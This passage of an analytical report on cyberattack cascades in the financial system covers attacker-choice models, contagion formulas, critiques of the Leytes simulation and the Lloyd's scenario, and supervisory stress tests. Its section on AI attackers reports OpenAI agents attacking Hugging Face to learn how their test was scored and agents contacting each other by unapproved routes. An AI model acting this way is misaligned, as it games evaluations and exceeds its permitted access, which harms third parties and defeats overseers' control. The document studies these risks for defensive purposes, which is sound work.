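None of the nine networks consisted of banks or public agencies, and the algorithm had a complete map of each. In finance, the operator of the wholesale payment system is obviously critical, so an attacker doesn't need an algorithm to identify it. An algorithm could be more useful for finding an obscure piece of software that hundreds of institutions share, but the attacker would first need to know which institutions use it. Defenders can use the same algorithms to decide what to protect, and supervisors have better data than attackers do.

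### When a shared component becomes the best target

Chapter 5 of Nagaraj and Lee's study deals with attackers who respond to a system's design. Their earlier formula for a common shock still applies when a shared component fails by accident, but in an attack, the probability of failure depends on how attractive the target is.

They compare an attack on a component that K members share with an attack on a single separate target:

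Gain from the shared component = λMK − c_c − Π_c

Gain from the separate target = λv − c_i

- M is the harm to each member if the shared component fails, and v is the harm from hitting the separate target.
- c_c and c_i are the costs of attacking the shared component and the separate target.
- Π_c is the penalty the attacker expects for hitting the shared component, such as prosecution or retaliation.
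- λ (lambda) is how much the attacker values harm relative to its own costs.

The shared component is the better target once K exceeds:

K* = (c_c + Π_c − c_i + λv) / (λM)

With c_c = 60, Π_c = 40, c_i = 10, v = 10 and M = 1, K* is 100 for an attacker with λ = 1 and 19 for an attacker with λ = 10, who cares much more about doing harm. A component with 50 members would therefore attract the second attacker but not the first.

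Better security at the shared component deters the attacker with λ = 1 more than the attacker with λ = 10. Raising c_c by 50 lifts K* from 100 to 150 for the first, but only from 19 to 24 for the second. The formula also assumes that an attack always succeeds. If attacks on the shared component work only half the time, K* doubles from 100 to 200 for the first attacker and from 19 to 38 for the second.

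In the earlier formula, adding members left the expected shortfall per member (the average loss in the worst 5% of cases) unchanged, but here it can rise because a larger group attracts more effort from the attacker. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, an attack on a group of K members succeeds with probability K/2,000, and each member has an ordinary loss of 0.15 M. The lower bound on expected shortfall per member is then 0.16 M for one member, 0.75 M for 60 and 1.15 M for 100 or more. If the group instead faced a fixed 3% chance of an accident, the lower bound would be 0.75 M at any size. An attacker who responds to size is therefore less dangerous than that accident until the group reaches 60 members, and more dangerous beyond that.

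The parameters are all illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say the attacker's aims, costs and AI capability are the hardest to estimate. The direction of the effect is more believable than any particular threshold. But even the direction depends on the assumption that the attacker gains more as the number of victims grows, which is plausible for a state that wants disruption but less so for a criminal who can collect only what one supplier can pay.

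### Choosing where to enter

The attacker also chooses where to start. Suppose a compromise spreads through a large random network with a branching ratio of 1.5. The giant component of nodes it can spread through then holds a share S of the network:

S = 1 − exp(−1.5 × S), so S = 58%

A compromise that starts at a random node has a 58% chance of starting inside that component. If it does, it reaches 58% of the network. Otherwise it soon dies out, so the average reach is S², or 34%. An attacker who picks a node inside the component reaches 58% every time.

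Choosing the starting point well matters most when S is about half. At a ratio of 2, a random start reaches 64% on average, compared with 80% for a chosen one. Below a ratio of 1, there is no giant component to target.

An attacker who can easily try many entry points also gains little from knowing which one is best. At a ratio of 1.5, the average reach is 48% with two random entry points and 54% with three.

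Segmentation, which divides a system so that a compromise in one part cannot reach the others, has the same weakness. If m equal segments are each as tightly connected inside as the whole network was, an attacker who enters s of them reaches:

Reach = s × S / m

| Segments entered, out of 10 | Share of the network reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 58% |

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that segments need separate credentials, identity systems and suppliers. Separating ten segments does little to stop an attacker who can enter all of them with one stolen login.

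The formula probably understates the benefit of segmentation, however. If defenders split a random network in half and cut every link between the halves, each node loses about half its links. The branching ratio inside each half falls from 1.5 to 0.75, so neither half can have a large outbreak, and each entry leads to only about four compromises in total. Most of a real segment's links are usually internal even before the split, so the benefit is likely to be smaller in practice.

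Attackers may also be able to raise the branching ratio. Raising it from 0.6 to 1 requires making each link 67% more likely to pass on a compromise, but raising it from 0.95 to 1 requires an increase of only about 5%. A system with a ratio just below 1 can therefore contain accidents but has very little margin against an attacker trying to push the ratio above 1.

### Second attacks and changing networks

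A second attack can cause a failure that neither attack would cause alone. Suppose a service with a 48-hour buffer loses its input for 30 hours, leaving 18 hours of buffer. The input returns for 10 hours, which restores 10 hours of buffer, and then stops for another 30. The service fails 28 hours into the second outage.

Nagaraj and Lee's game ends after one attack, so it can't be used to study repeated attacks. Brazil had two attempted thefts through different payment providers within about two months in 2025, but it isn't clear whether the same people were responsible. Without better evidence about how attackers time their attempts, a modeller has to try many gaps between attacks and look for the most damaging.

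The network can also change during an attack. Defenders cut links, as Brazil's central bank did in the first of those cases, and this also stops payments unrelated to the theft. Attackers can create links that no one had mapped. In OpenAI's July 2026 test, agents contacted one another by routes that a diagram of approved connections would not have shown.

### Defences that move the attack

Better detection may push attackers towards methods that defenders can't see. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a detectable route and an undetectable one that causes irreversible harm. As the defender spends more on detection, the share of effort on the undetectable route rises from 14% to almost 100%, and the harm through that route rises from 0.15 to 0.40 in arbitrary units. They conclude that detection contributes to the worst outcomes.

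In the same example, however, total harm falls from about 1.08 to 0.40, because the detectable route is no longer worthwhile for the attacker. Detection makes the outcome worse only if the irreversible harm is so much more serious than the other harm that the total doesn't matter. The model also has no option for attackers to give up, though some presumably would once most of their effort brought less reward.

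Nagaraj and Lee calculate that a defender facing a capable enough attacker should spend everything on prevention and nothing on detection. In their example, the threshold is an attacker capability of 2.46. It rises only to 3.69 if detection doesn't divert the attacker at all, so the result comes mostly from their assumption that prevention reduces the worst harm very quickly. That makes it a poor reason for a bank to stop spending on detection.

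The case for prevention itself is stronger. Prevention here means making some irreversible actions impossible, for example with a payment limit that no login can override. This leaves attackers fewer opportunities and less reason to try. In the model, removing half the opportunities also halves the attacker's effort, so the rate of catastrophes falls by 75%.

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulated network of 200 firms, as in Baker and Lee's model, firms left to themselves spend too little on protection. Requiring each firm to invest the amount best for the whole group reduced expected harm in the simulation by 39%.

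### What past incidents leave out

Criminals who want money cause most recorded cyber incidents. Nagaraj and Lee argue that these attackers avoid systemically important targets because such targets are well defended and attacking them brings a strong response from the authorities. An attacker who wants to cause a crisis may not appear in the record until the crisis happens. More years of data on ordinary incidents would then reveal little about the worst case.

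They illustrate this with a 4% chance of a catastrophe that causes a loss of 10 units, while ordinary losses are much smaller. The worst 4% of cases are all catastrophes, so their average loss is 10 units whatever criminals do. An analyst with data only on criminals would miss this.

But the 4% is an assumption, and most of the result depends on it. If the chance of a catastrophe were 0.1%, catastrophes would make up only a tenth of the worst 1% of cases, and ordinary losses would matter again. The argument shows that a quiet record is weak evidence of safety, but it can't show how likely a catastrophe is.

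It also understates what the record contains. NotPetya and Iran's attacks on American financial institutions provide some evidence about attackers who aim to disrupt, but not about attackers who wait for a financial crisis before acting. Nagaraj and Lee recommend stress tests that start from an imagined successful attack instead of past losses, which seems sensible as long as nobody mistakes the scenario for a forecast.

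### How much the attacker knows

Nagaraj and Lee assume that the attacker knows the system's architecture. But Baker and Lee, in their index for the United States, assume that attackers know little about each firm's importance to the financial system.

In the model, stronger defences offset the extra attention that an attractive firm gets from attackers, but only if the firm expects that attention. A firm that attackers find four times as attractive as it expects would be four times as vulnerable. The index could therefore be much too low for a firm whose importance attackers understand better than the firm does.

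Neither assumption fits every part of the system. The EU publishes its list of critical technology suppliers, so attackers almost certainly know that those suppliers matter. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) modelled attacks on American infrastructure and found that public sources often contained everything needed to plan a devastating one. But the software inside a bank is harder to observe than a power line, and banks themselves may not know whom their suppliers rely on. Attackers probably know which institutions are important but know much less about what would make them fail.

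### An older dispute about probabilities

Risk analysts had already argued about intelligent attackers in the context of terrorism. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of biological attacks with probabilistic risk analysis, a method from engineering. A common version is:

Risk = probability of attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences

A committee of the US National Research Council objected to probabilistic risk analysis of terrorism because terrorists observe defences and adapt to them. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) argues that analysts can estimate probabilities for the current defences and revise them when the defences change. Numbers also prevent misunderstandings. In 1951, US intelligence called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and the analysts who wrote this turned out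 to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker may act on information the defender doesn't have. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at both. An ordinary analysis predicts attack B and puts the whole budget there. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't:

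| Defence | Expected lives saved if the attacker always chooses B | Expected lives saved if the attacker checks B first |
|---|---|---|
| All at B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Split between A and B | 480,000 | 576,000 |

Splitting the budget is now better, although nobody's initial estimates have changed. In a later exchange, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox added that analysts can't account for knowledge that only the attacker has. They recommend considering every attack probability consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

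For cyberattacks, the better method depends on the attacker. A bank that faces thousands of opportunistic criminals can estimate how many will attack, because no single criminal's research changes the total much. A determined group that studies the bank for months is more like the attacker in Brown and Cox's example. AI makes such research easier, so more attackers are likely to study their options before they choose.

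Brown and Cox also point out that giving the attacker better information can prevent an attack. If the attacker can check both A and B, then 28% of the time it finds that neither would work and does not attack. With many targets, this benefit nearly disappears. If ten targets each have a 30% chance of being vulnerable, all ten are secure less than 3% of the time.

A compromise called adversarial risk analysis assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims, abilities and reasoning, then works out what each kind of attacker would do. Banks, Gallego and colleagues describe the general method in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020). *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents it as an answer to the faults of both ordinary risk analysis and game theory. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) applies it to attackers who observe a firm's defences before they act.

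In the example with a shared component and 50 members, a defender who thinks that 10% of attackers have λ = 10 and the rest have λ = 1 would estimate a 10% chance that the next attacker will prefer the component. Assigning these probabilities makes the defender's guess explicit but no more accurate.

### Attacker–defender models

Modelers can also leave out the probability of an attack and look for the most damaging one. In an attacker–defender model, the attacker chooses what to disable within a limited budget, and the operator then runs what is left as well as possible. The attacker picks the combination that does the most damage even after the operator's best response. A fuller version adds a first step in which the defender decides what to protect.

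Suppose three data centres can each process 60 payments a second, and customers send 100 a second. If one centre stops, the other two can handle everything. If two stop, 40 payments a second go unprocessed. When each centre has an independent 1% chance of being down, two or more are down together only about 0.03% of the time, but an attacker who can disable two centres causes that outage at the first attempt.

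Protecting one centre doesn't help, because the attacker disables the other two, but protecting two prevents the loss completely. Ranking the centres by the damage from losing each one alone wouldn't show this, because all three would score zero. Brown and colleagues similarly criticise ranked lists because the best two things to protect may not include the best single one.

They call the assumption of a perfectly informed attacker "strong but prudent", because a less informed attacker cannot do more damage. That is true for a given attack budget, but the defender has to guess how many targets the attacker can hit. They therefore advise running the model over a range of budgets. *Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2014) later used the same family of models to study how infrastructure can keep operating through disruptive events in general.

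These models are easiest to apply to physical capacity. A version for finance would also have to include how banks and depositors react, which engineers can't calculate the way they calculate flow through a pipeline. The basic version includes only one attack and one response, so it doesn't cover a second attack during the recovery. It also doesn't show how much protection is worth buying, because it treats a one-in-a-million worst case the same as one that is likely next year.

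### Which limits apply to an AI system

Human attackers have incomplete knowledge and limited money, fear retaliation, and make mistakes. An AI system acting without human direction would share some of these limits, but not necessarily all.

Costs are already falling. The table applies the formula for K* to the earlier example, first with both break-in costs reduced by 90% and then with the fear of retaliation removed as well:

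| | K* for λ = 1 | K* for λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 19 |
| Break-in costs 90% lower | 55 | 14.5 |
| Break-in costs 90% lower and no fear of retaliation | 15 | 10.5 |

Once break-ins are easy, the expected penalty is the main thing that still deters the attacker with λ = 1 from attacking the shared component. Nobody can imprison an AI system or threaten its country. Its developer can shut it down, but this prevents an attack only if the system takes the risk of shutdown into account or someone notices in time. In July 2026, the prospect of being caught did not stop about 700 of OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. The incident is a reason not to assume that the threat of punishment would deter an AI system as it does a government or a criminal, though it doesn't show how other systems would behave.

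Incomplete knowledge is a firmer limit. AI can read public documents quickly, but it can't read a bank's private network diagrams without first getting into the bank's systems. An attacker using AI may need those diagrams less, though, because trying many entry points gives most of the benefit of choosing the best one. The number of attempts therefore matters, and each attempt uses computing power and raises the chance of detection.

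Mistakes reduce the success of a planned attack. In the 2025 spying campaign that Anthropic reported, Claude gave its operators some login details that didn't work. But mistakes can also make an attack more harmful than anyone intended, as happened when NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake at the same time, which could stop a whole attack or do similar damage in many places.

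An AI system's aims may fit the formula worst of all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem mainly to have wanted to know how their test was scored. If an attacker doesn't value harm, λ is zero, and the formula predicts no attack on a shared component of any size. But an AI system might break into a shared component to get information or access that would help with a task. A component that serves many institutions is likely to hold more of both, so it could still become a more attractive target as it grows.

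## Estimates of the whole cascade

Most studies estimate one step of a cascade, such as the payments that fail when a bank stalls. Few attempt to estimate the whole cascade, because each added step requires more assumptions. A simulation of a compromised AI supplier and an insurance market's scenario of an attack on payment systems both attempt it, and put losses in the trillions of dollars.

### From one AI supplier to 220 banks

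Leytes published the simulation in September 2026. It uses a randomly generated network of 60 AI suppliers, which sell services such as fraud screening and credit decisions, and 220 banks of very different sizes. The network has 2,476 service links and 1,400 exposures between banks. The average bank uses 11 suppliers. The median supplier serves 32 banks, and the largest serves 194.

Each run starts with a compromised supplier and covers 25 to 30 days. The same three steps repeat every day:

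1. A compromised supplier has a 10% chance of compromising each other supplier with which it shares at least one client bank. It then has an 18% chance of recovering, which makes it immune.
2. Suppliers that are still compromised may impair their clients. Impairment runs from 0 to 1 and rises by 0.10 to 0.35 at a time, most often at banks that rely heavily on AI and on that supplier.
3. Banks with an impairment of 0.40 or more pass losses to their counterparties. A bank defaults when the losses it receives exceed 94% of its capital.

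A compromise that started at a leading supplier reached 43 suppliers at its peak and impaired 128 banks. About eight banks defaulted. The mean loss was $1.6 trillion, roughly a quarter of the capital of all 220 banks.

| Scenario | Banks impaired (mean) | Mean loss | Loss exceeded in 1 run in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading supplier | 128 | $1.6 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| One mid-ranking supplier | 71 | $0.2 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
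| One minor supplier | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Two leading suppliers at once | 187 | $3.0 trillion | $5.9 trillion |
| One leading supplier, patching takes twice as long | 152 | $2.3 trillion | $4.8 trillion |
| One leading supplier, more links between banks | 141 | $2.1 trillion | $4.4 trillion |

The leading suppliers score about three times as high as the mid-ranking ones on Leytes's measure of criticality but cause eight times the loss, because their clients include more of the largest banks. Doubling the patch time increased the number of impaired banks by 19%, much less than Leytes's own rule of thumb predicts. Under that rule, the number would double to 256, which is more than the 220 banks in the system.

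### Where the simulation goes wrong

Leytes warns that the data don't represent any real country and that nobody should read the results as a forecast. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells financial-crime software to banks and so is the kind of supplier the simulation describes.

The simulation's weakest step is its calculation of losses. If a bank has an exposure of 100 to another bank whose impairment is 0.5, the simulation records a loss of 27.5, even if the impaired bank is only frozen and will pay in full later. In the published algorithm, a bank's impairment never falls, even after its suppliers recover. Much of the $1.6 trillion may therefore be late payments counted as losses. The simulation includes fire sales only by reducing the losses a bank can bear from 100% to 94% of its capital, so it doesn't model falling asset prices.

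The spread among suppliers is hardly more realistic. Two suppliers can serve the same bank without having any connection through which an intruder could move. Leytes concedes that real spread depends on shared code and login systems, and the 10% daily chance is an assumption with no data behind it. It gives a very high branching ratio:

41 other suppliers within reach × 0.10 / 0.18 = about 23

This formula counts a supplier again each time the compromise reaches it. Counting each supplier only once gives a ratio of about 16. The figure of 41 is also questionable, because it equals the average number of banks per supplier. The formula needs the average number of other suppliers that share a client, which can't exceed 59. No plausible correction brings the ratio close to 1, though. With 41 suppliers within reach, the daily chance would have to be below 0.5% for the ratio to fall below 1.

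Such a ratio doesn't fit the results. A minor supplier probably has fewer connections than average, but even with ten connections it would have only about a 9% chance of recovering before it compromised another supplier. The compromise should then soon reach the leading suppliers. Yet when it started at one minor supplier, it reached only six suppliers at its peak, and when Leytes started it at ten minor suppliers at once, it impaired only about 27 banks. Adding a second leading supplier also nearly doubled the mean loss, although the compromise should have reached it from the first within days. The code may use a narrower spreading rule than the paper describes.

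Leytes ran each scenario in the table only 20 times, and other comparisons used six or eight runs per case. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, chance alone could move the $1.6 trillion figure by about $400 billion in either direction, which could explain the apparent effect of more links between banks. The figure for the worst 1 run in 20 depends on one or two runs.

The simulation has no government layer, and its attacker strikes once and never reacts. It also treats an outage, corrupted data and stolen data alike, although banks recover from them very differently. Its broad conclusions are that widely used suppliers and slow patching make a cascade worse. These are believable, but they follow almost directly from how Leytes built the simulation, and the dollar figures add nothing to them.

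### The Lloyd's scenario

*Illuminating cyber crime* (Lloyd's, 2023) describes a scenario that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, developed with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In the scenario, attackers hide malicious code in routine updates to software that financial firms use to confirm transactions and verify payments. The updates go out to tens of thousands of networks, and several financial organisations come under attack at the same time.

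The loss is the world output that would disappear over five years:

| Severity | Stated chance in the next five years | Also described as | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | 1 in 30 years | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | 1 in 200 years | about $9 trillion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | 1 in 1,000 years | $16 trillion |

The $9 trillion is inferred from the other figures. The headline loss of $3.5 trillion is the average of all three losses, weighted by their probabilities, and is less than 1% of world output over the period. Multiplying the $3.5 trillion by the combined probability of 3.94% gives the expected loss of about $140 billion.

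The two descriptions of the probabilities contradict each other. An event that happens once in 30 years on average has about a 16% chance of happening in any five, while a 3.32% chance in five years means once in about 150 years. The percentages match the "1 in 30" labels only if they are yearly probabilities, which would make the expected loss over five years around $650 billion instead of $140 billion.

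Little evidence supports either version. Lloyd's acknowledges in *Counting the economic cost* that there are few precedents for estimating how often such an attack would occur or what it would cost. It also says that most payment firms run their own software and may have few dependencies in common, so an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to become systemic. That is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which updates spread the attack to so many networks. The British government has also judged a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

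More than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums pass through the Lloyd's market, so Lloyd's has a commercial reason to publicise large potential losses. It also has a reason to estimate them accurately, because its members would pay some of the claims.

The Lloyd's and Leytes figures are both in the low trillions, but they measure different losses, so their similar size doesn't corroborate either one. Leytes adds up losses inside an invented banking system over about a month. Lloyd's estimates lost output worldwide over five years, using measures such as each country's e-commerce and the productivity of its financial sector. Lloyd's published account doesn't trace the shock from one bank to the next, so readers can't check at which step the damage arises.

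Central bank findings have been less dramatic. *Cyber resilience stress testing from a macroprudential perspective* (Vermeulen, Sydow and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 model of the Dutch banking sector that covered problems with the euro area's payment system and a bank run caused by a cyber incident. In the model, a systemic event was possible, but only under rather extreme conditions.

### Testing banks instead of modelling them

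Supervisors have instead told banks that an attack has succeeded and asked what they would do. The ECB (2024) gave 109 banks a scenario in which every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All the banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery of their systems and prove that it had worked.

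The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. Among other things, it wants banks to be able to assess their dependence on critical technology suppliers and estimate their own losses from an attack. If some banks can't yet do that for themselves, an outside modeller is unlikely to do it well for all of them. The recovery tests could provide much better figures than modellers now assume, but the ECB's statement on the results gives no recovery times.

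The test also couldn't show a cascade. *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (Baudino, 2026) explains that in tests focused on individual firms, each firm assumes that it alone has been attacked. The Danish supervisor also included three data centres that banks share. In its scenario, customers first saw wrong amounts in their accounts, and then an attack on a supplier took important services down for at least seven days. The supervisor did not allow the banks to assume that they could restore the systems themselves.

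The Bank of England tests the system as a whole. In 2022 it asked firms to model corrupted data in a retail payment system, and in 2024 it tested the settlement of wholesale transactions. The 2024 test had three versions: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer attack.

A bank that suspects an intruder in a shared system can protect itself by disconnecting, but then it can't process transactions there. A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that firms' decisions about disconnecting would determine how well they could limit the damage to financial stability. Firms also need to know in advance when they would reconnect. In a cascade model, by contrast, a bank disconnects or stops paying whenever a number crosses a threshold the modeller picked.

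The same test showed that firms could help keep key markets running by sending the most important payments another way. But wholesale services are often complex and custom-built, so it may be impossible to move the payments elsewhere, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025). Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* reports that participants modelled the scenario well but didn't fully understand how much disruption to payments the Bank's Financial Policy Committee would tolerate.

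None of these tests produced a single loss figure. Baudino argues that no one number captures the effect of a cyberattack, and that a financial model can represent only one of the many ways an attack might unfold. The tests are also limited because firms have months to prepare answers they would need within minutes in a real attack, and they mostly report on themselves. Authorities publish little about the tests because the details could help attackers.

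Scenarios are beginning to include AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. According to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page, the 2026 test covers the failure of a cloud provider, with findings due in summer 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 test will include the most advanced AI models. In a December 2026 exercise, financial authorities will coordinate their response to several AI-related incidents at once.

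### Exercises with governments

The research organisation RAND has run similar exercises for governments, the layer that both big estimates leave out. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model, funded by the ministers' own government, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government then lost its influence over the first developer.

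The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They didn't know how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exercise, run four times, in which participants played the US president's national security advisers. It began with a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that no human controlled. The participants wanted very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the agents had already spread as far as the scenario assumed.

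RAND scripted the attack and its success, so the exercises can't be used to estimate how likely such an attack is. They do show a delay that cascade models leave out. While ministers argue over who is responsible, the services that depend on the failed systems are using up their buffers. A modeller could easily add this delay, but would be unlikely to guess its causes without watching people try to decide.

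### From a compromised supplier to missed payments

The chain from a supplier to the payment system is short enough to estimate by hand. Suppose an attack on a supplier has already succeeded. The payments that banks fail to make on the day they are due, measured in days' worth of normal payments, are then:

Missed payments = D × min(1, C × R × W × H)

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
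| C: share of all payments, by value, that the supplier's clients send | 0.7% | 3.2% | 15% | The real supplier attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied; the median supplier's share of banks in Leytes |
| R: share of the clients' payments that need the supplier | 10% | 32% | 100% | Assumption |
| W: share of those payments that clients can't send another way | 25% | 50% | 100% | 46% on the first day of the real attack; the rest of the range is an assumption |
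| H: increase because other banks hoard | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | No hoarding; roughly the effect in the four-bank example |
| D: business days until service returns | 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 | An outage of a few hours; a week, as in the Danish test |

Each middle value is the geometric mean of the low and high values. Together, the middle values give 1.1% of one day's payments, or about $33 billion at Fedwire's 2018 average of $2.85 trillion a day.

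The estimate is $250 million with every input at its low value and $4.3 trillion, about 17,000 times as much, with every input at its high value. Such extremes are unlikely. If the inputs vary independently and each doubling within a range is equally likely, nine out of ten results fall between about $3 billion and $310 billion. But the inputs may well move together. For instance, staff may have fewer workarounds in the attacks whose damage takes longest to repair.

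If the attacker chooses the supplier instead of hitting one at random, the middle estimate rises about 65-fold, to 74% of a day's payments, or $2.1 trillion. This assumes that payments can't be made without the supplier's product, so R is 100%, and that its clients send between 50% and 88% of all payments. The low end is about the share sent by the five most active banks on Fedwire, and the high end is the share of banks that use Leytes's largest supplier.

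The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from low to high while the others stay at their middle values. The results are percentages of one day's payments.

| Input changed | Random supplier | Chosen supplier |
|---|---|---|
| C: clients' share of payments | 0.25% to 5.3% | 56% to 98% |
| R: payments that need the supplier | 0.36% to 3.6% | fixed |
| D: days until service returns | 0.36% to 3.6% | 23% to 235% |
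| W: payments with no other route | 0.57% to 2.3% | 37% to 148% |
| H: hoarding | 0.81% to 1.6% | 52% to 105% |

When the outage hits a random supplier, the clients' share of payments matters most, because suppliers differ so much in size. When an attacker chooses the supplier, that share is already fixed, so the length of the outage matters most. A supervisor worried about accidents should therefore find out which institutions use which suppliers, while one worried about a targeted attack would gain more from speeding up recovery.

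Choosing the supplier also makes the outcome easier to predict. The highest result for a chosen supplier is 80 times the lowest, compared with 17,000 times for a random one. An attacker could get some of the advantage of choosing well by using AI to compromise many suppliers at once. Compromising ten average suppliers with different clients would multiply the middle estimate by ten.

The calculation for a chosen supplier assumes that a suitable product exists and that the attack on it works. The largest banks usually connect to Fedwire directly, so the product would have to be something other than a payment connection. The estimate also stops at missed payments. Extending it to defaults, forced sales and unpaid pensions would require more inputs, most of them less certain. If each of three further steps had only a tenfold range, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest would grow another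 thousandfold.

### Working backwards

A range that wide is no use as a forecast, but the same formula can answer a narrower question. A reverse stress test, like the one Eisenbach and colleagues ran for small banks, works back from an unacceptable outcome to the smallest events that could cause it. Suppose the authorities decide that banks must never miss more than a fifth of a day's payments. The share of payments that would have to depend on a single supplier, C × R, is then 20% / (W × H):

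| Conditions on the day | Share of payments that must depend on the supplier |
|---|---|
| Clients reroute three quarters of the payments, and nobody hoards | 80% |
| Middle values | 29% |
| No workarounds, and hoarding doubles the damage | 10% |

Supervisors could now use supplier registers and payment data to check whether any supplier carries more than 10% of payments, and whether any carries more than 29%. They wouldn't need to estimate the chance of an attack, which nobody knows. Based on the table, one possible remedy for a supplier above the limit is for banks to improve their workarounds. If a bank with no workaround becomes able to reroute half its payments, the system can bear twice as much dependence.

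Working backwards also resembles how an adaptive attacker plans, since both look for the smallest action that is enough to produce a given outcome. Vermeulen and colleagues add that reverse tests could uncover hidden weaknesses and points at which a slightly larger shock does far more damage. They expect these tests to be easier to run on a supervisor's model of the whole system than through questionnaires to individual banks.

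The method can also include government. If the unacceptable outcome is a day on which pensions go unpaid, modelers work out how long the state's computers can be down before that happens. In the earlier example of a chain of four services, engineers had to restore the data centre by hour 26 for the treasury to keep making payments. That deadline doesn't depend on who attacked or how likely the attack was.

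For a reverse test, somebody first has to decide what outcome is unacceptable. The European officials in RAND's exercises had no agreed threshold for a crisis, and the firms in the Bank of England's 2024 test didn't fully understand the threshold that applied to them. A reverse test can also find only the routes in its model, so it would miss a dependency that nobody has recorded. Like an attacker–defender model, it leaves out how likely an attack is, so it can't show how much protection is worth buying.

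## What limits the spread and speeds recovery

Defenders can limit the damage from a cascade by reducing the number of organisations that fail at the start, reducing the number of further failures each one causes, keeping services running longer, or restoring them sooner. Most measures do only one of these.

| Measure | What it changes in the cascade |
|---|---|
| Segmentation with separate credentials | The branching ratio |
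| More than one supplier | The number of organisations that fail at the start |
| Manual fallback | The share of payments and services that stop |
| Offline copies of bank records | Recovery time after corruption, and trust in the balances |
| Rebuilding systems from nothing | Recovery time when intruders may still be inside |
| Emergency central bank lending | Cash shortages and forced sales |
| Extended settlement hours | Payments that miss the day's deadline |
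| Payment holidays | Defaults by firms that have money but can't move it |

### Segments and spare suppliers

Segmentation works only if each segment has its own credentials. A barrier between a bank's card system and its payment system won't stop someone whose stolen login opens both. Adrian and colleagues note that in the vast majority of attacks CrowdStrike detected, intruders used no malware and moved along authorised routes. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter from the ECB to the banks it supervises, advises them to assume that intruders will get past the outer defences. It recommends segmentation, logins that give each user as little access as possible, and continuous checks on users, devices and programs.

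The evidence that network segmentation limits an attack's spread is mostly indirect. Better internal barriers might have stopped NotPetya from spreading beyond Ukraine, but this is hard to prove.

Suppose an attacker has to enter five segments to stop a bank's payments, and each attempt on a segment has an independent 30% chance of success. The attacker gets into all five about 0.2% of the time with one try at each, and 87% of the time with ten. AI lets attackers make extra tries with little effort, so segmentation also needs monitoring that cuts them off after the first few.

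Having a second supplier limits how many organisations one flaw can stop. After NotPetya, customers with at least five suppliers in the affected industry had no measurable loss. But a bank may need years to move its accounts to different software, whereas a manufacturer can book another freight company within days. The second supplier's software therefore has to be running and tested before an attack.

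An adaptive attacker can also get in through the extra supplier. If each supplier with access to a bank has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten is compromised is 18%. Banks can avoid most of this risk by giving a standby supplier no access until they need the service.

### Working by hand

Switching to manual processes kept payments moving during the supplier attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied, and kept tax revenue coming in when ransomware hit Costa Rica. In both cases, people lost time on steps they could have prepared in advance, such as authorisations and training.

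Even a well-rehearsed team has to choose which payments to send first. Suppose a bank owes 10,000 payments worth $100 billion, and the largest 500 make up $80 billion of that. Staff who enter 100 payments an hour can send 80% of the value in five hours if they start with the largest. This prevents shortages at other banks, but 9,500 payments remain unsent, probably including most people's wages.

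Manual work also gives an adaptive attacker a new opportunity. Someone who disables a bank's computers knows that staff will switch to phones and paper, and can now use AI to imitate a customer's voice or writing. Calling customers back on a number agreed in advance reduces the danger but slows the work.

### Getting trustworthy records back

An offline copy of a bank's records protects them from an intruder who controls the bank's network. In the United States, members of an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor store encrypted copies of customer accounts every night, in a common format that another institution can use if the original bank can't recover.

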